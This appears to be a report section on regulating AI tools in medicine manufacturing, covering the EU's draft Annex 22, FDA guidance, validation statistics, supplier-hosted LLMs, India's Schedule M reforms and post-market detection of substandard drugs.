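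Manufacturers must also record how many times they have used the test data, because repeated attempts can produce a pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 inadequate versions of a model, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). An inspector who sees 20 attempts in the log can ask about the 19 failures. None of these precautions helps if the test labels share an error with the training data, as they would if the same laboratory measured both against the same damp reference standard.

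### Explanations and confidence scores

During testing, the system should record which features of the input led to each decision, and someone should check that they make sense. The draft mentions SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. For a simple linear model with independent inputs, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average:

contribution of x₁ = b₁ × (x₁ − average x₁)

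In the earlier sensor example, x₁ had a weight of 100. If its average is 0.90 and damp air raises it to 0.98, its contribution is 100 × 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The explanation correctly attributes the high reading to that wavelength, but it doesn't show whether water or the drug caused it. Someone who expects the wavelength to respond to the drug would not notice a problem. The draft also calls for these explanations during testing but not during routine production, when damp air is more likely.

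For images, the equivalent is a heat map of the areas that influenced the decision. It can show that a network rejects vials because of a reflection in the background rather than a crack. But a sensible heat map for the cracks a network finds provides no information about the cracks it misses.

The draft also suggests that a model should report "undecided" when its confidence is very low. For example, a factory might accept tablets with a defect probability below 0.30, reject those above 0.60 and send the rest to a person. Reviewers can then concentrate on a small number of borderline tablets. However, if the model mistakes a defect for normal variation and gives it a probability below 0.30, the tablet is still accepted.

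### Once the model is running

After approval, any change to the model, the system around it, the process or the physical objects that the model examines needs a documented assessment. A factory that switches to a coarser filler, for example, must consider whether to retest its near-infrared model. If the supplier changes the filler without telling the factory, the factory won't know to start change control and has to rely on monitoring.

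The draft requires two kinds of monitoring. Staff have to check whether the inputs still resemble those the manufacturer planned for, which can reveal a new powder or a failing lamp. They also have to check the model's performance. This implies some new inspections or laboratory tests, because staff can't calculate a camera's sensitivity without knowing which tablets are really defective. The draft lets the manufacturer decide how often to do them. If a sensor that controls the drug feeder reads high, the factory could therefore make many substandard batches between two checks.

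Human review can partly replace testing. If a person makes the final decision and the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly, the draft requires the manufacturer to record the reviews and monitor the reviewer's training and consistency. For the more critical processes, a person may have to check every output. Bhandari says most teams know much more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

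Consistency is also not enough, because a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent. The quality team in Bhandari's case approved each wrong classification because it looked plausible. The team found the error only when it compared several months of results by site. If one deviation in ten is normally high-risk, the probability of seeing no high rating is 59 per cent across five deviations (0.9⁵) but only 0.5 per cent across fifty (0.9⁵⁰). Even a careful reviewer cannot detect such a pattern by checking outputs one at a time.

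Drapeau proposes more demanding tests of reviewers, such as whether, under realistic time pressure, they notice an invented reference, an unsupported cause or an altered fact. This would improve on the draft, which does not specify how manufacturers should measure reviewers' performance.

### Why the drafters excluded language models

The draft bars generative AI, LLMs and continuously learning models from critical uses, but gives little explanation beyond its definitions. The main reason seems to be repeatability. As Drapeau explains, validation only works if the system in use stays close enough to the one that passed the test. A continuously learning model may not meet that condition, and an LLM may fail on an input it handled correctly in the test.

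In *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), its page for a workshop on the draft, EMA asks outside experts whether guardrails (controls that check or block what a model receives or produces) can reliably prevent or contain hallucinations and fabricated data. It also asks about uses in which a deficiency is hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. A specification that omits a DEG test is one example. EMA's other question is whether some decisions should stay off limits to AI whatever the safeguards.

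A lack of repeatability alone is a weak reason to exclude every LLM. A manufacturer can run an open-weight LLM on its own computers, keep its parameters fixed and switch off the random choice of words. With some care, the same input will then give the same output. The draft would still exclude this LLM by name, yet an image classifier with fixed parameters would remain within scope even if it kept making the same mistake. Errors that reviewers can't easily see are a stronger reason, because an LLM can make them even when its answers never vary.

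### Industry's case for a risk-based rule

ISPE argues that risk is a matter of degree, while the draft divides uses into critical and non-critical. ISPE recommends building on ICH's three levels of impact and allowing any type of model in critical uses if the manufacturer can justify it. Manufacturers would then need less evidence for an LLM that searches for old deviations than for one that recommends releasing a batch. According to EMA (2026), industry associations made the same request at a meeting with regulators in February 2026, and asked for LLMs to be allowed in critical uses "if supported by a robust risk-based framework".

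ISPE also proposed changes to many of the individual clauses:

| Subject | Draft Annex 22 | ISPE's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Models in critical uses | Static and deterministic only | Any type, with controls that match the risk |
| Performance | At least as good as the old process | Equivalent or better, where a comparison is possible |
| Separate test data | Principle plus detailed methods | Principle, with less detail on methods |
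| Records of testing | Include the test data and, where relevant, the physical objects | No explicit list of these items |
| Human review | May cover every output | Depends on risk, with software flagging unusual results |

ISPE's request for flexibility on model types is stronger than some of its other proposals. If a factory discards its test vials, for example, an inspector can't repeat the test, and the manufacturer can't use the vials to check a later version of the model. Flagging only unusual results would also have missed the error in Bhandari's case, because each classification looked normal. ISPE's members largely work for the companies that would have to follow the rules, so they know the practical difficulties but also have an interest in lighter rules.

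Another argument is that GMP already manages people, who are also unpredictable. Drapeau observes that two reviewers, or one reviewer on two days, may judge the same record differently. GMP manages this through training, procedures and named responsibility. IFPMA warns that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people because they are less familiar with the tools. The comparison is fair but limited, because different reviewers tend to make different mistakes, while one LLM could make the same omission in every factory that uses it.

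### The problem of a supplier's model

Most LLMs come from an outside supplier, which makes several of the draft's controls hard to apply. Drapeau argues that users cannot prove their test data is independent if they don't know what the supplier used in training. If a test case was in the training data, the model may reproduce the answer it was trained on, and its score will then overstate its ability on new cases.

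This objection is only partly right, because the draft allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training has finished. A factory could test an LLM on its own confidential deviation reports written after training ended. The training data might still contain similar reports, but this test would provide much better evidence than a public benchmark could. The factory would need to know when training ended, and it might need a new set of reports if the supplier updated the model.

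Version control depends mainly on the factory's contract with the model's supplier. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can change the parameters, the hidden instructions or the safety filters without the factory knowing, in which case the factory's change control procedure never begins. A contract can require fixed versions and advance notice of changes, and a factory that runs the model itself avoids most of the problem. EMA asked the workshop how manufacturers that use cloud services could maintain independent audits and see what has changed.

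Explanations and confidence scores are harder to fix. When an LLM explains its answer, the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. A high probability for the next word doesn't mean the sentence is true. Confidence scores are even less useful for catching omissions, because a test missing from a specification has no words to which the model could assign a low probability. Current models may estimate their own uncertainty better than older ones did, but a factory would have to demonstrate that for its own task.

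AI agents make this harder because they take actions as well as produce text. The word "agent" does not appear in the draft, but an agent built on an LLM would fall under the exclusion, and one that adapts during use would also count as dynamic.

Drapeau proposes testing the person and the model together, as factories already test the operator and the room together for sterile filling. Operators carry out their normal tasks but fill the containers with nutrient broth instead of medicine. If microbes grow, the whole operation fails, whether the room or the operator's technique was at fault. For an LLM, testers would give a reviewer and a particular version of the model records with known errors, then count how many errors the pair misses. A new reviewer, model version or task would require a reassessment.

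This is probably the best basis for a risk-based rule, since it measures the outcome that matters to patients. But companies have published almost no such results for batch review, so regulators would have little evidence for setting the conditions. An outright exclusion is cruder but easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check what kind of model the factory uses.

### Where the European text stands

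The consultation ran until 7 October 2025. EMA's official count was about 1,300 comments, while ISPE's article on the Danish agency gives 5,600. Neither source explains the difference.

By May 2026, EMA was openly considering whether to look at a model's impact and safeguards instead of whether it is deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters would decide. The group then held a workshop, with an open session on 30 June and a closed one for the drafters on 1 July. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations and technical societies, including ISPE, as leaders of all six topics. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators. It expected to report on the experts' contributions, but no report appears to have been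 published.

Official documents give different dates for the final text of Annex 22. In February 2026, EMA expected to publish it by the end of the year. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the text to the European Commission. *Final Minutes* (EMA, 2026), from a June meeting, gives early 2027 for publication. The last two dates are compatible if the Commission publishes the text a few months after receiving it. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

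Annex 22 may not take effect as soon as it is published. For example, the Commission published a revised annex on reference samples in June 2026, and it took effect in September. Until Annex 22 takes effect, EU inspectors can question a factory's use of AI under the general rules on validation, documentation and computerised systems, but they cannot cite the draft's exclusion as a binding requirement.

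### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in regulatory decisions about medicines contains no comparable ban on a type of model. It asks whether a model's output is credible enough for one defined use. A camera that checks how much liquid is in each vial shows how the seven steps work:

1. Define the question, which here is whether each vial contains the right volume.
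2. Define the context of use. The camera checks every vial, and the laboratory also measures a sample.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, including the data, the performance measures and the tests.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
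7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

An error may be serious because an underfilled vial could harm a patient. The camera has less influence because the factory also relies on laboratory measurements. Without those measurements, the same camera would carry more risk and need stronger evidence. If the evidence falls short at the last step, the manufacturer can add other checks, collect more data, change the model or abandon the proposed use.

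The guidance covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and IFPMA confirms that this includes manufacturing. It excludes drug discovery and uses that only make work more efficient without affecting quality or patient safety. A sensor model that supports batch release would be covered, while software that schedules maintenance staff probably would not. The FDA could act against Purolea without this guidance because the quality unit's ordinary duties gave it sufficient grounds.

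The seven steps fit a wide range of models, but they rely heavily on the manufacturer's own judgement of risk. The guidance sets no universal limit for missed defects, and a company that underestimates the model's influence will plan too little testing. Drapeau still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026, and there is no sign that the FDA has finalised it. Even a final version would be a recommendation, unlike the GMP regulations, which are binding.

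### Common principles and common words

The EMA and the FDA jointly published guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026. IFPMA welcomed them but noted that they don't specifically address manufacturing. The principles may help the agencies reason in similar ways, but a factory cannot use them to determine how many cracked vials to include in a test.

The agencies are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026. Mistakes can happen when people use the same term in different senses. In machine learning, for example, developers use a validation data set to adjust a model before the final test, which is quite different from validation in the GMP sense. A supplier could truthfully say that it has "validated" a model without having produced the evidence that GMP requires.

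The EU also has a general AI Act. Pütz (2025), in *AI in the GMP Environment*, suggests that the Act could class many pharmaceutical uses as high-risk, which would bring duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. IFPMA says the Act needs further interpretation before companies know how it applies to them. A separate proposal, the Biotech Act, would require EMA to produce AI guidance for several stages of a medicine's life, including manufacturing. The European Parliament and member states were still negotiating the proposal in June 2026.

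Inspectors may get more practical help from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates align their GMP standards. GMP-Verlag, which published Pütz's article, reports that the PIC/S committee supported a new expert group on AI at its meeting in Istanbul on 2–3 November 2026. According to IFPMA, WHO is preparing "points to consider" for inspectors on advanced manufacturing, including AI. By November 2026, neither project appeared to have produced any requirements for factories.

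### Which factories the rules reach

A factory that exports medicines to the EU has to meet EU GMP wherever it operates. Once Annex 22 takes effect, an Indian tablet maker that supplies Germany would have to follow it for those tablets. So would a Chinese plant that makes the active ingredient, although the EU might find it harder to check a supplier several steps back in the supply chain.

EU authorities have agreements to recognise inspections by partners including the United States, Japan, Canada, Switzerland and Australia, so they don't inspect every medicine factory themselves. Since October 2025, the agreement with the United States has also covered FDA inspections in other countries, so an FDA inspection of an Indian factory may replace a European one. If the EU keeps its exclusion of LLMs and the United States adopts no equivalent, the FDA inspector may have no reason to look for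 breaches of the EU rule.

PIC/S could help spread Annex 22 outside Europe. EMA's inspectors are writing the annex in cooperation with the scheme, which had 57 member authorities at the start of 2026. PIC/S (2025) also announced that Kathleen Sinninger of the FDA would chair the scheme in 2026 and 2027. But the scheme is not legally binding. When it adopted the revised annex on reference samples, it invited members outside Europe to copy the text into their own rules. A regulator might copy Annex 22 promptly, amend it or leave it out.

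IFPMA's March 2026 overview of official texts lists no AI rules for medicine factories from an Indian, Chinese or African regulator, but it covers only selected jurisdictions, so this is weak evidence that none exist. EMA's work plan lists training on EU GMP standards for India and China, as well as training for the African Medicines Agency. Ghana's regulator has begun the process that leads to an application for PIC/S membership, and PIC/S reports that four other African regulators, including Senegal's, have discussed doing the same. Joining would bring these regulators closer to the European standard, but wouldn't automatically put an AI annex into national law.

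National rules govern medicines sold only in the country where they are made. Coldrif was reportedly one of them, so European inspectors had no reason to examine it. A manufacturer in the same position could use an LLM to write the specification for its next syrup without breaching Annex 22, even after the annex takes effect. It would still have to comply with its own country's GMP rules, and patients' protection would depend on someone at the factory or the national regulator noticing if a test was missing.

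## How factory and regulator capacity change the risk in low-income markets

A sensor that reads 8 points high leads to the same weak tablets in any factory. Whether they reach patients depends on who else tests them and who has the power to stop them. Many factories and regulators in low- and middle-income countries lack the money and skilled staff for these checks. That shortage is also the best argument for using AI there, since a mediocre tool may still improve on what a factory does now.

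### The checks behind the model

In a well-resourced system, a laboratory tests at least some batches without relying on the model. Staff in the quality unit would notice if a syrup's specification lacked a test for diethylene glycol (DEG). The factory audits its ingredient suppliers, and large customers audit the factory. Government inspectors examine the validation records. If the factory sells a bad batch anyway, its records show where the batch went, and the regulator can force a recall.

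As a hypothetical example, suppose two factories use equally accurate models that wrongly pass some bad batches. In the first, the laboratory misses 10 per cent of these batches, the reviewer misses 30 per cent of those, and the customer misses half of what remains, so 1.5 per cent reach patients (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5). In the second, the laboratory lacks the right instrument and misses 60 per cent, an overworked reviewer misses 80 per cent of those, and the customer checks nothing, so 48 per cent reach patients. A batch that the model wrongly passes is 32 times as likely to reach patients from the second factory because the later checks there are weaker.

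Several of these checks are known to be weak in India, where the problems are best documented. *Rational use and regulatory stewardship for paediatric cough syrups in India* (Chandra and Unnikrishnan, 2026) lists underpowered laboratories, fragmented regulators and overreliance on suppliers' certificates among the reasons DEG poisonings recur. Policy Circle's *Revised Schedule M spells trouble for pharma MSMEs* also reports staff turnover of around 25 to 30 per cent at small and medium-sized drug companies. If that is a yearly rate, about half the people a factory trains to run a new tool will have left two years later.

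### What a regulator's maturity level means

WHO uses more than 250 indicators to rate national medicines regulators from level 1 to level 4, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Achieves Major Milestone in Medicines Regulation Reaching WHO Maturity Level 3*. At level 1, a country has only some elements of a regulatory system, and at level 2 its regulator partly performs the essential functions. WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*, a WHO press release from August 2026, describes level 3 as a stable, well-functioning and integrated system and level 4 as an advanced one that keeps improving. WHO assesses functions including licensing, factory inspection, laboratory testing and market surveillance.

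By December 2025, 62 countries had a regulator that had reached level 3 or had full or transitional status as a "WHO Listed Authority", according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). That status is a separate recognition for advanced regulators. The 62 countries are about a third of WHO's 194 member states at the time, but only 19 had reached level 3 or 4 through the benchmarking tool. Some of the other two-thirds have no level, because WHO has supported assessments in only 98 countries.

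In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach WHO maturity level 3. *Zimbabwe’s MCAZ Achieves WHO Maturity Level 4*, a blog post by the consultancy Sathguru, reports that Zimbabwe has since moved from level 3 to level 4, the first country in Africa and the fourth worldwide to do so.

A level describes the regulator, not the factories it oversees, and it may cover only some products. South Africa's level 3 status, which WHO's experts recommended it keep in 2026, is for vaccines. Level 3 also does not show that inspectors can judge an AI model. Inspectors can be good at finding dirty equipment and missing signatures without knowing whether a vendor tested its camera on the same vials it used for training.

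Inspection capacity matters more as countries make more of their own medicines. A regulator can often rely on foreign inspections for imported medicines, but it may be the only inspector of a factory that sells only at home. Ethiopia's regulator reached level 3 in 2025, and allAfrica's *Building Ethiopia's Pharmaceutical Future* (2026), a World Bank feature, reports that local factories now provide more than 40 per cent of the country's medicine supply. WHO helped train factory inspectors in 2025 through coached audits in Tanzania and Ghana, among other countries. The new African Medicines Agency is meant to help national regulators share such work, but only 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified its treaty by October 2026, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026).

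For some medicines, WHO partly makes up for a weak national regulator. Its prequalification programme assesses products that international donors buy, such as HIV and malaria drugs, and inspects their manufacturers. WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, 135 of them on site, but the department lost 35 experienced staff that year. A cough syrup made for local pharmacies would not normally go through this programme.

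### Low prices and borrowed certificates

Public hospitals and health programmes often buy medicines by tender, and many choose the lowest bid. They see the price but can't easily see how carefully the factory tested its ingredients. Small manufacturers have the most to gain from skipping a test because they spread its cost over fewer bottles. In a hypothetical example, an outside DEG test that costs 5,000 rupees adds 0.25 rupees per bottle for a factory that makes 20,000 bottles from the tested solvent, but only 0.025 rupees for one that makes 200,000.

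A supplier's certificate makes it seem acceptable to skip testing an ingredient, even though the certificate may describe a different drum, as in the Haitian and Coldrif cases. Chandra and Unnikrishnan want buyers to give weight to quality in tenders, and they want penalties that make cheating more expensive than compliance. Their argument is sound in principle, but their commentary doesn't estimate how many bad batches low prices cause. WHO has had a certification scheme for pharmaceutical starting materials since 2003 and began consulting on a revision in 2025.

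Outlook Business' *Over 60% of Small Pharma Units May Face Closure* reports that about 8,500 of India's nearly 10,500 pharmaceutical factories are micro, small or medium units, most of them run by companies with a single plant. Such a company can't move production elsewhere while it repairs a faulty line, so it loses all its income if it stops production.

Oversight has also been stricter for exports than for medicines sold in India. After Indian syrups killed children abroad, India began requiring in June 2023 that government-approved laboratories test cough syrups before export. The Wire reported after the Coldrif deaths that India had not imposed the same rule on syrups for Indian patients. Rutendo Kuwana, who leads WHO's work on substandard and falsified medicines, acknowledged the progress on exports but told Reuters that India still had "a lot to do".

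### India's new factory rules

In December 2023 India rewrote Schedule M, the part of its drug rules that covers GMP, to bring it close to WHO's standard. The new text adds requirements for risk management, equipment qualification and supplier approval. It also covers computerised systems, so a factory that uses AI for GMP work should already have to validate the software, control access to it and keep an audit trail.

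Laafon's *CDSCO Revised Schedule M* (2026), a log kept by a consultancy that sells compliance services, lists the compliance deadlines. Companies with a yearly turnover above 2.5 billion rupees had to comply by June 2024. Smaller ones had until December 2024, or until the end of 2025 if they filed an upgrade plan. The rules have applied to every factory since 1 January 2026.

Udaya Bhaskar of the All India Drugs Control Officers' Confederation argued that the latest deaths could have been avoided if India had kept to its original deadline for the reform. The timing fits his argument, since the poisoned batch of Coldrif dates from May 2025, five months after that deadline. But inspectors found falsified data at the factory, and a company willing to do that could also have ignored a stricter rule. Keeping the original deadline would probably have helped only if someone had inspected the plant.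 *Compromised quality of medicines* (Srinivasan and Johari, 2026) likewise describes the reform as an upgrade to WHO standards "if implemented".

According to an industry estimate in Laafon's log, only about 1,700 of 6,500 small and medium units that fell short of GMP had submitted a gap analysis or an upgrade plan by December 2025. In Gujarat, 639 of 647 units had filed, compared with 116 of 655 in Himachal Pradesh, a major centre of drug production. Policy Circle estimates that compliance can cost a medium-sized unit more than 10 to 20 million rupees.

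Outlook Business warned that more than 60 per cent of small and medium manufacturers might have to close. Koul reported in *Health ministry unlikely to extend Schedule M GMP deadline for MSME pharma* that the ministry had nevertheless signalled it was unlikely to extend the deadline again. By April 2026, inspectors in Himachal Pradesh had visited 270 units and found about 70 (26 per cent) not operating. That is well below the forecast, but the figure covers only one state, and some of those factories may have stopped for other reasons.

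National inspection figures suggest that regulators are making a serious effort but have limited reach. In *'Erring pharma companies': Over 1000 cough syrup manufacturers undergo intense audits* (Bajeli-Datt, 2026), a minister reports risk-based inspections of more than 1,040 premises since December 2022 and more than 950 actions against manufacturers, from warning letters to cancelled licences. The ratio of actions to premises probably overstates how common violations are, because inspectors chose factories they considered risky and one factory can receive several notices. Authorities also audited more than 1,100 cough syrup makers, out of roughly 1,300 by Laafon's figures. At the pace of the risk-based inspections, visiting all 10,500 factories once would take more than 35 years. State inspectors also make routine visits, so this is not the actual interval between inspections, but a factory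 could run a faulty model for a long time before a specialist team saw it.

The national regulator, CDSCO, can inspect a factory and recommend action, but the state licensing authority usually decides whether to stop production or suspend the licence. webindia123's *Instant freeze on substandard drugs* (2026) describes a draft rule, published in November 2026, that would let national and state authorities suspend a licence as soon as a government laboratory reports a critical failure, such as the wrong amount of active ingredient, poor dissolution or toxic contamination. The manufacturer would get its licence back only after finding the cause, correcting it and passing an inspection. Authorities must now ask the manufacturer for an explanation first, and the medicine can stay on sale in the meantime.

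Kumar (2026) reports in the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia that the small-industry association Laghu Udyog Bharati wrote to the prime minister to oppose the draft as harmful to small and medium firms. A wrong laboratory result could close an innocent company's only factory, so a fast second test would be a sensible safeguard. But waiting for an explanation is hard to defend when a syrup is poisoned.

Other proposals would give outsiders more information. *Drug Companies May Be Named Publicly* (Sharma, 2026) reports that India may publish the names of companies facing recalls or the loss of a licence. A March 2026 draft rule, described in *Health Ministry Proposes New Rules for Post-Approval Drug Manufacturing, Quality Changes* (Roy, 2026), would require manufacturers to report changes to processes, excipients, specifications and testing. A factory that replaced a laboratory test with a prediction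 model would probably have to report the change.

### Four ways AI could add to the risk

The best-supported risk is that a model performs poorly in a factory it was not developed for. The earlier cases of the second spectrometer, the second tablet dataset and the packaging site show this for sensors, cameras and text tools. Small factories in hot and humid places would probably have the same problem, though this is an inference. Laafon names air handling among the areas where Indian units tend to fail first. A factory that can't control its humidity is likely to have damp powder in the monsoon, and in the earlier example damp air made a sensor read 8 points high. A vendor that calibrated the sensor in an air-conditioned plant might never have tested it on damp powder.

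Factories may also buy software they can't test, though this too is an inference from their documented reliance on suppliers' certificates. Like a certificate of analysis, a vendor's accuracy figure describes the product under the vendor's conditions and may not apply at the factory. To test whether a camera misses fewer than 1 per cent of defective vials, a factory needs 299 defective vials. A factory that fills 50,000 vials a year, one in a thousand of them defective, would take about six years to collect that many. It could make defective vials deliberately, but that also takes skilled staff.

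There is one documented case of a company using AI in place of scarce experts, the American firm Purolea. The new Indian rules could plausibly tempt other small companies to do the same, because the rules require far more documents from firms that struggle to keep trained staff. According to Laafon, companies can usually fix gaps in documentation within weeks, while problems with buildings, air handling and water systems take much longer to fix. An LLM could speed up the paperwork without improving the factory. Upgrade plans would then be a poorer guide to which companies are serious about improving, and inspectors would have to rely more on what they see on site.

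A fault in one vendor's product could also affect many factories at once. This has happened with ingredients, when Huahai's contaminated valsartan ended up in several companies' tablets, but it is only plausible for AI. If 50 factories use separate tools, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given year, an average of one factory a year has a fault. If all 50 share one tool with the same 2 per cent chance, the average is still one, but in most years no factory is affected, and about once in 50 years all of them are. A small regulator might manage one recall a year but not 50 at once. If it suspended every licence immediately, patients could face a shortage as well.

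Factories that use the same AI tool can learn of its faults sooner if they share their findings. Suppose each factory has a 5 per cent chance per month of noticing a fault. A single factory would take 20 months on average, but there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of 50 would notice it in the first month (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The others benefit only if that factory tells the vendor and the vendor warns them. A company that fears losing its licence may prefer to fix the problem quietly.

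Uneven oversight could make all four risks worse for domestic patients. A company might carefully validate a tool for medicines it exports to Europe, where rules are stricter, but use it on its domestic line without local checks. The history of export testing makes this plausible, but it is not a documented practice.

### Compared with what?

The fair comparison for an AI tool in a small Indian or African factory is with the factory's current checks, which may be a supplier's certificate and a quick look at the tablets, rather than with a fully staffed laboratory in Switzerland.

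The next table uses invented figures to show how the answer changes with the factory and the defect. For weak tablets, existing checks miss 10 per cent of bad batches at the well-equipped factory and 80 per cent at the small one, while the AI tool misses 30 per cent at both. For DEG in syrup, existing checks miss 1 per cent of bad batches at the well-equipped factory and 80 per cent at the small one, and the tool can't detect DEG. The example assumes that the tool's errors are independent of those made by the existing checks.

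| Factory and defect | Bad batches sold per 1,000, existing checks only | With the tool added | With the tool replacing the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-equipped, weak tablets | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| Small, weak tablets | 800 | 240 | 300 |
| Well-equipped, DEG in syrup | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Small, DEG in syrup | 800 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool cuts the small factory's failures by more than half, even if the factory drops its other checks, although it would be a poor replacement for a good laboratory. For DEG contamination, replacing the other checks with the tool makes matters worse in both factories. The table leaves out batches that the tool itself spoils, for example when a biased sensor controls the drug feeder. This risk is a good reason for a factory with no independent test to let the sensor raise alarms but not adjust the process.

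AI could also bring expertise to companies that can't afford consultants, because an LLM costs far less. A pharmacist running a small syrup factory could ask one which tests a drum of propylene glycol needs. A current model would very likely mention diethylene glycol (DEG), because DEG poisonings are so well known. It could also translate a pharmacopoeia method into the operators' language or point out that a supplier's certificate has no result for DEG.

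How much AI helps depends on why factories fail. Chandra and Unnikrishnan argue that India's repeated DEG deaths come from weak deterrence and enforcement, not "a lack of knowledge about the risks". If they are right, better advice will achieve little at a factory that skips tests to save money, though a cheaper test might help. But Purolea's owner said she had not known about process validation, and a better answer from the AI might have helped her. Small manufacturers probably include both kinds, and AI can do more for those that want to comply but don't know how.

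There is little direct evidence of how these tools affect risk in low-income markets. The deployments with the most published detail are at companies such as Merck and Vertex, which have laboratories to check their sensors, so the results don't show what would happen at a plant without such a laboratory. The Bamako study of paracetamol tablets is more relevant. It suggests that collecting local calibration data is feasible in a low-income country, but it was not a trial in a working factory. A useful trial would introduce a tool in some small factories before others and have an independent laboratory test samples from all of them, to see whether fewer bad batches left the factories that had the tool.

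### What a small factory would need

A small factory that relies on an AI tool should keep any test for a hazard the tool can't detect. For syrup, that means testing every container of high-risk solvent for diethylene glycol (DEG), in the factory's own laboratory or an outside one.

The factory also needs to compare the tool with a laboratory on its own products. This can cost less than expected because a few batches may be enough to reveal a large error. If the differences between a sensor and the laboratory have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of n independent comparisons has a standard error of 3/√n. Nine batches give a standard error of 1 point, so the factory would know the sensor's average error to within about 2 points either way. That is enough to reveal an error of 8 points, but not one of 1 point. Nine units would be far too few to test a camera that looks for rare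 defects. The factory should repeat the comparison in the wet season, and again after a change of excipient supplier or software version.

The vendor contract should guarantee fixed software versions and notice of changes, and require the vendor to tell all its customers when one of them finds a fault. At least two people in the factory need to understand the tool's limits, because staff leave quickly. One of them must have the authority to hold a batch that the tool has passed. The factory also needs another way to test its products when the tool is out of use. Otherwise, it will be under pressure to trust a doubtful reading rather than stop production.

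Small factories could share the most expensive part of testing. A trade association or public laboratory could keep a set of cracked vials, underdosed tablets and contaminated solvents, and test each vendor's product on it before factories buy. If 50 factories shared the cost of 299 defective vials, each would pay for about six. Each factory would still have to do its own comparison on site, because a product that passes in a public laboratory can fail beside a damp tablet press. WHO's new network of medicine-testing laboratories, which welcomed 21 members in 20 countries in 2025, could develop common methods for these tests.

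## How bad batches are found after sale, and how many are missed

After a factory sells a bad batch, patients depend on post-market surveillance, which is the sampling, testing and reporting used to find bad medicines already on sale. An investigation can begin with a patient's unexpected illness or with a planned survey of shops and clinics. Most of the poisoned syrups were found because patients fell ill, and many people died. Weak tablets rarely cause an illness that anyone would trace to them, so a survey is often the only realistic way to find them.

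### From a sick patient to a recall

Suppose a pharmacy sells weak antibiotic tablets from a licensed factory, and a patient takes the full course but gets worse. If she stays at home or goes to a different clinic, the doctor who prescribed the tablets never learns that they failed. Even if she goes back, the doctor may not suspect the tablets, because a wrong diagnosis, a resistant infection or missed doses would explain the failure just as well.

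Somebody then has to find tablets from the same batch. A patient who has finished the course has none left, and a pharmacy that sells tablets loose or in cut strips may have thrown away the batch number. Testing tablets from the next batch on the shelf may not reveal the problem, because that batch may be good.

The sample then goes to a laboratory. WHO's draft guidance on screening devices (2026) warns that demand for testing in poorer countries often exceeds laboratory capacity, so unsafe medicines may stay on sale until the result arrives. The laboratory also has to choose the right test. According to WHO, about two-thirds of the samples that fail a dissolution test pass the tests for identity and drug content, so a laboratory that skips dissolution will clear them. Published surveys from low- and middle-income countries seldom cover impurities because the reference standards are expensive.

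If the laboratory confirms the fault, the national regulator has to warn the public and any other country that received the batch. According to WHO, some regulators have trouble reporting to it because of poor internet connections, but delegates at a 2023 meeting of member states thought that policy obstacles within countries might be harder to solve. The last step is the recall, which depends on sales records that show where the batch went and recovers only what patients have not yet taken.

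Coldrif syrup was on sale for months before one state alerted another. The laboratory then confirmed the poison in two days. It took much longer for anyone to suspect the syrup, even though the poison caused a striking illness.

### Why a weak dose looks like the disease

Kidney failure is rare in children, so a few cases can alarm a hospital, but failed treatment is common. In a hypothetical example, 100 clinics each treat ten children for pneumonia with the same antibiotic. Treatment fails in 15 per cent of children who get the full dose and in 20 per cent of those who get a weak batch. The weak batch causes 50 extra failures across all the clinics, but the average clinic sees two failures instead of 1.5, and no doctor would notice the difference.

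Evidence of a bad batch also tends to be lost. When an antibiotic fails to cure a child's pneumonia, the doctor will usually try another, and if the child recovers, nobody has a reason to test the first. If the child dies, the death will probably be attributed to pneumonia rather than to the drug.

A weak cancer drug is harder still to notice, because many patients don't respond even to the right dose and it can take months to find out. The weak drug might also cause fewer side effects, which patients would welcome. Suppose tumours shrink in 60 per cent of patients on the full dose and in 50 per cent on a weak one. An oncologist with 20 patients on the weak product would expect ten responses instead of twelve. But even with a good product, chance would typically shift the number by about two in either direction (√(20 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 2.2). A study would need about 385 patients on each product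 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

Poor-quality cancer medicines reach patients. The Union for International Cancer Control told WHO's Executive Board that several widely used cancer medicines had fallen short in quality assessments, according to statements published by the Fight the Fakes Alliance (2026), a coalition against bad medicines.

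Tablets with 92 per cent of the dose, like those from the biased sensor described earlier, would be even less noticeable. Warfarin is a partial exception because doctors check its effect with regular blood tests. A doctor who saw too little effect would probably raise the dose, which would hide the fault. When the patient moved to a correct batch, the raised dose would be about 9 per cent too high (1 ÷ 0.92), and the risk of bleeding would increase.

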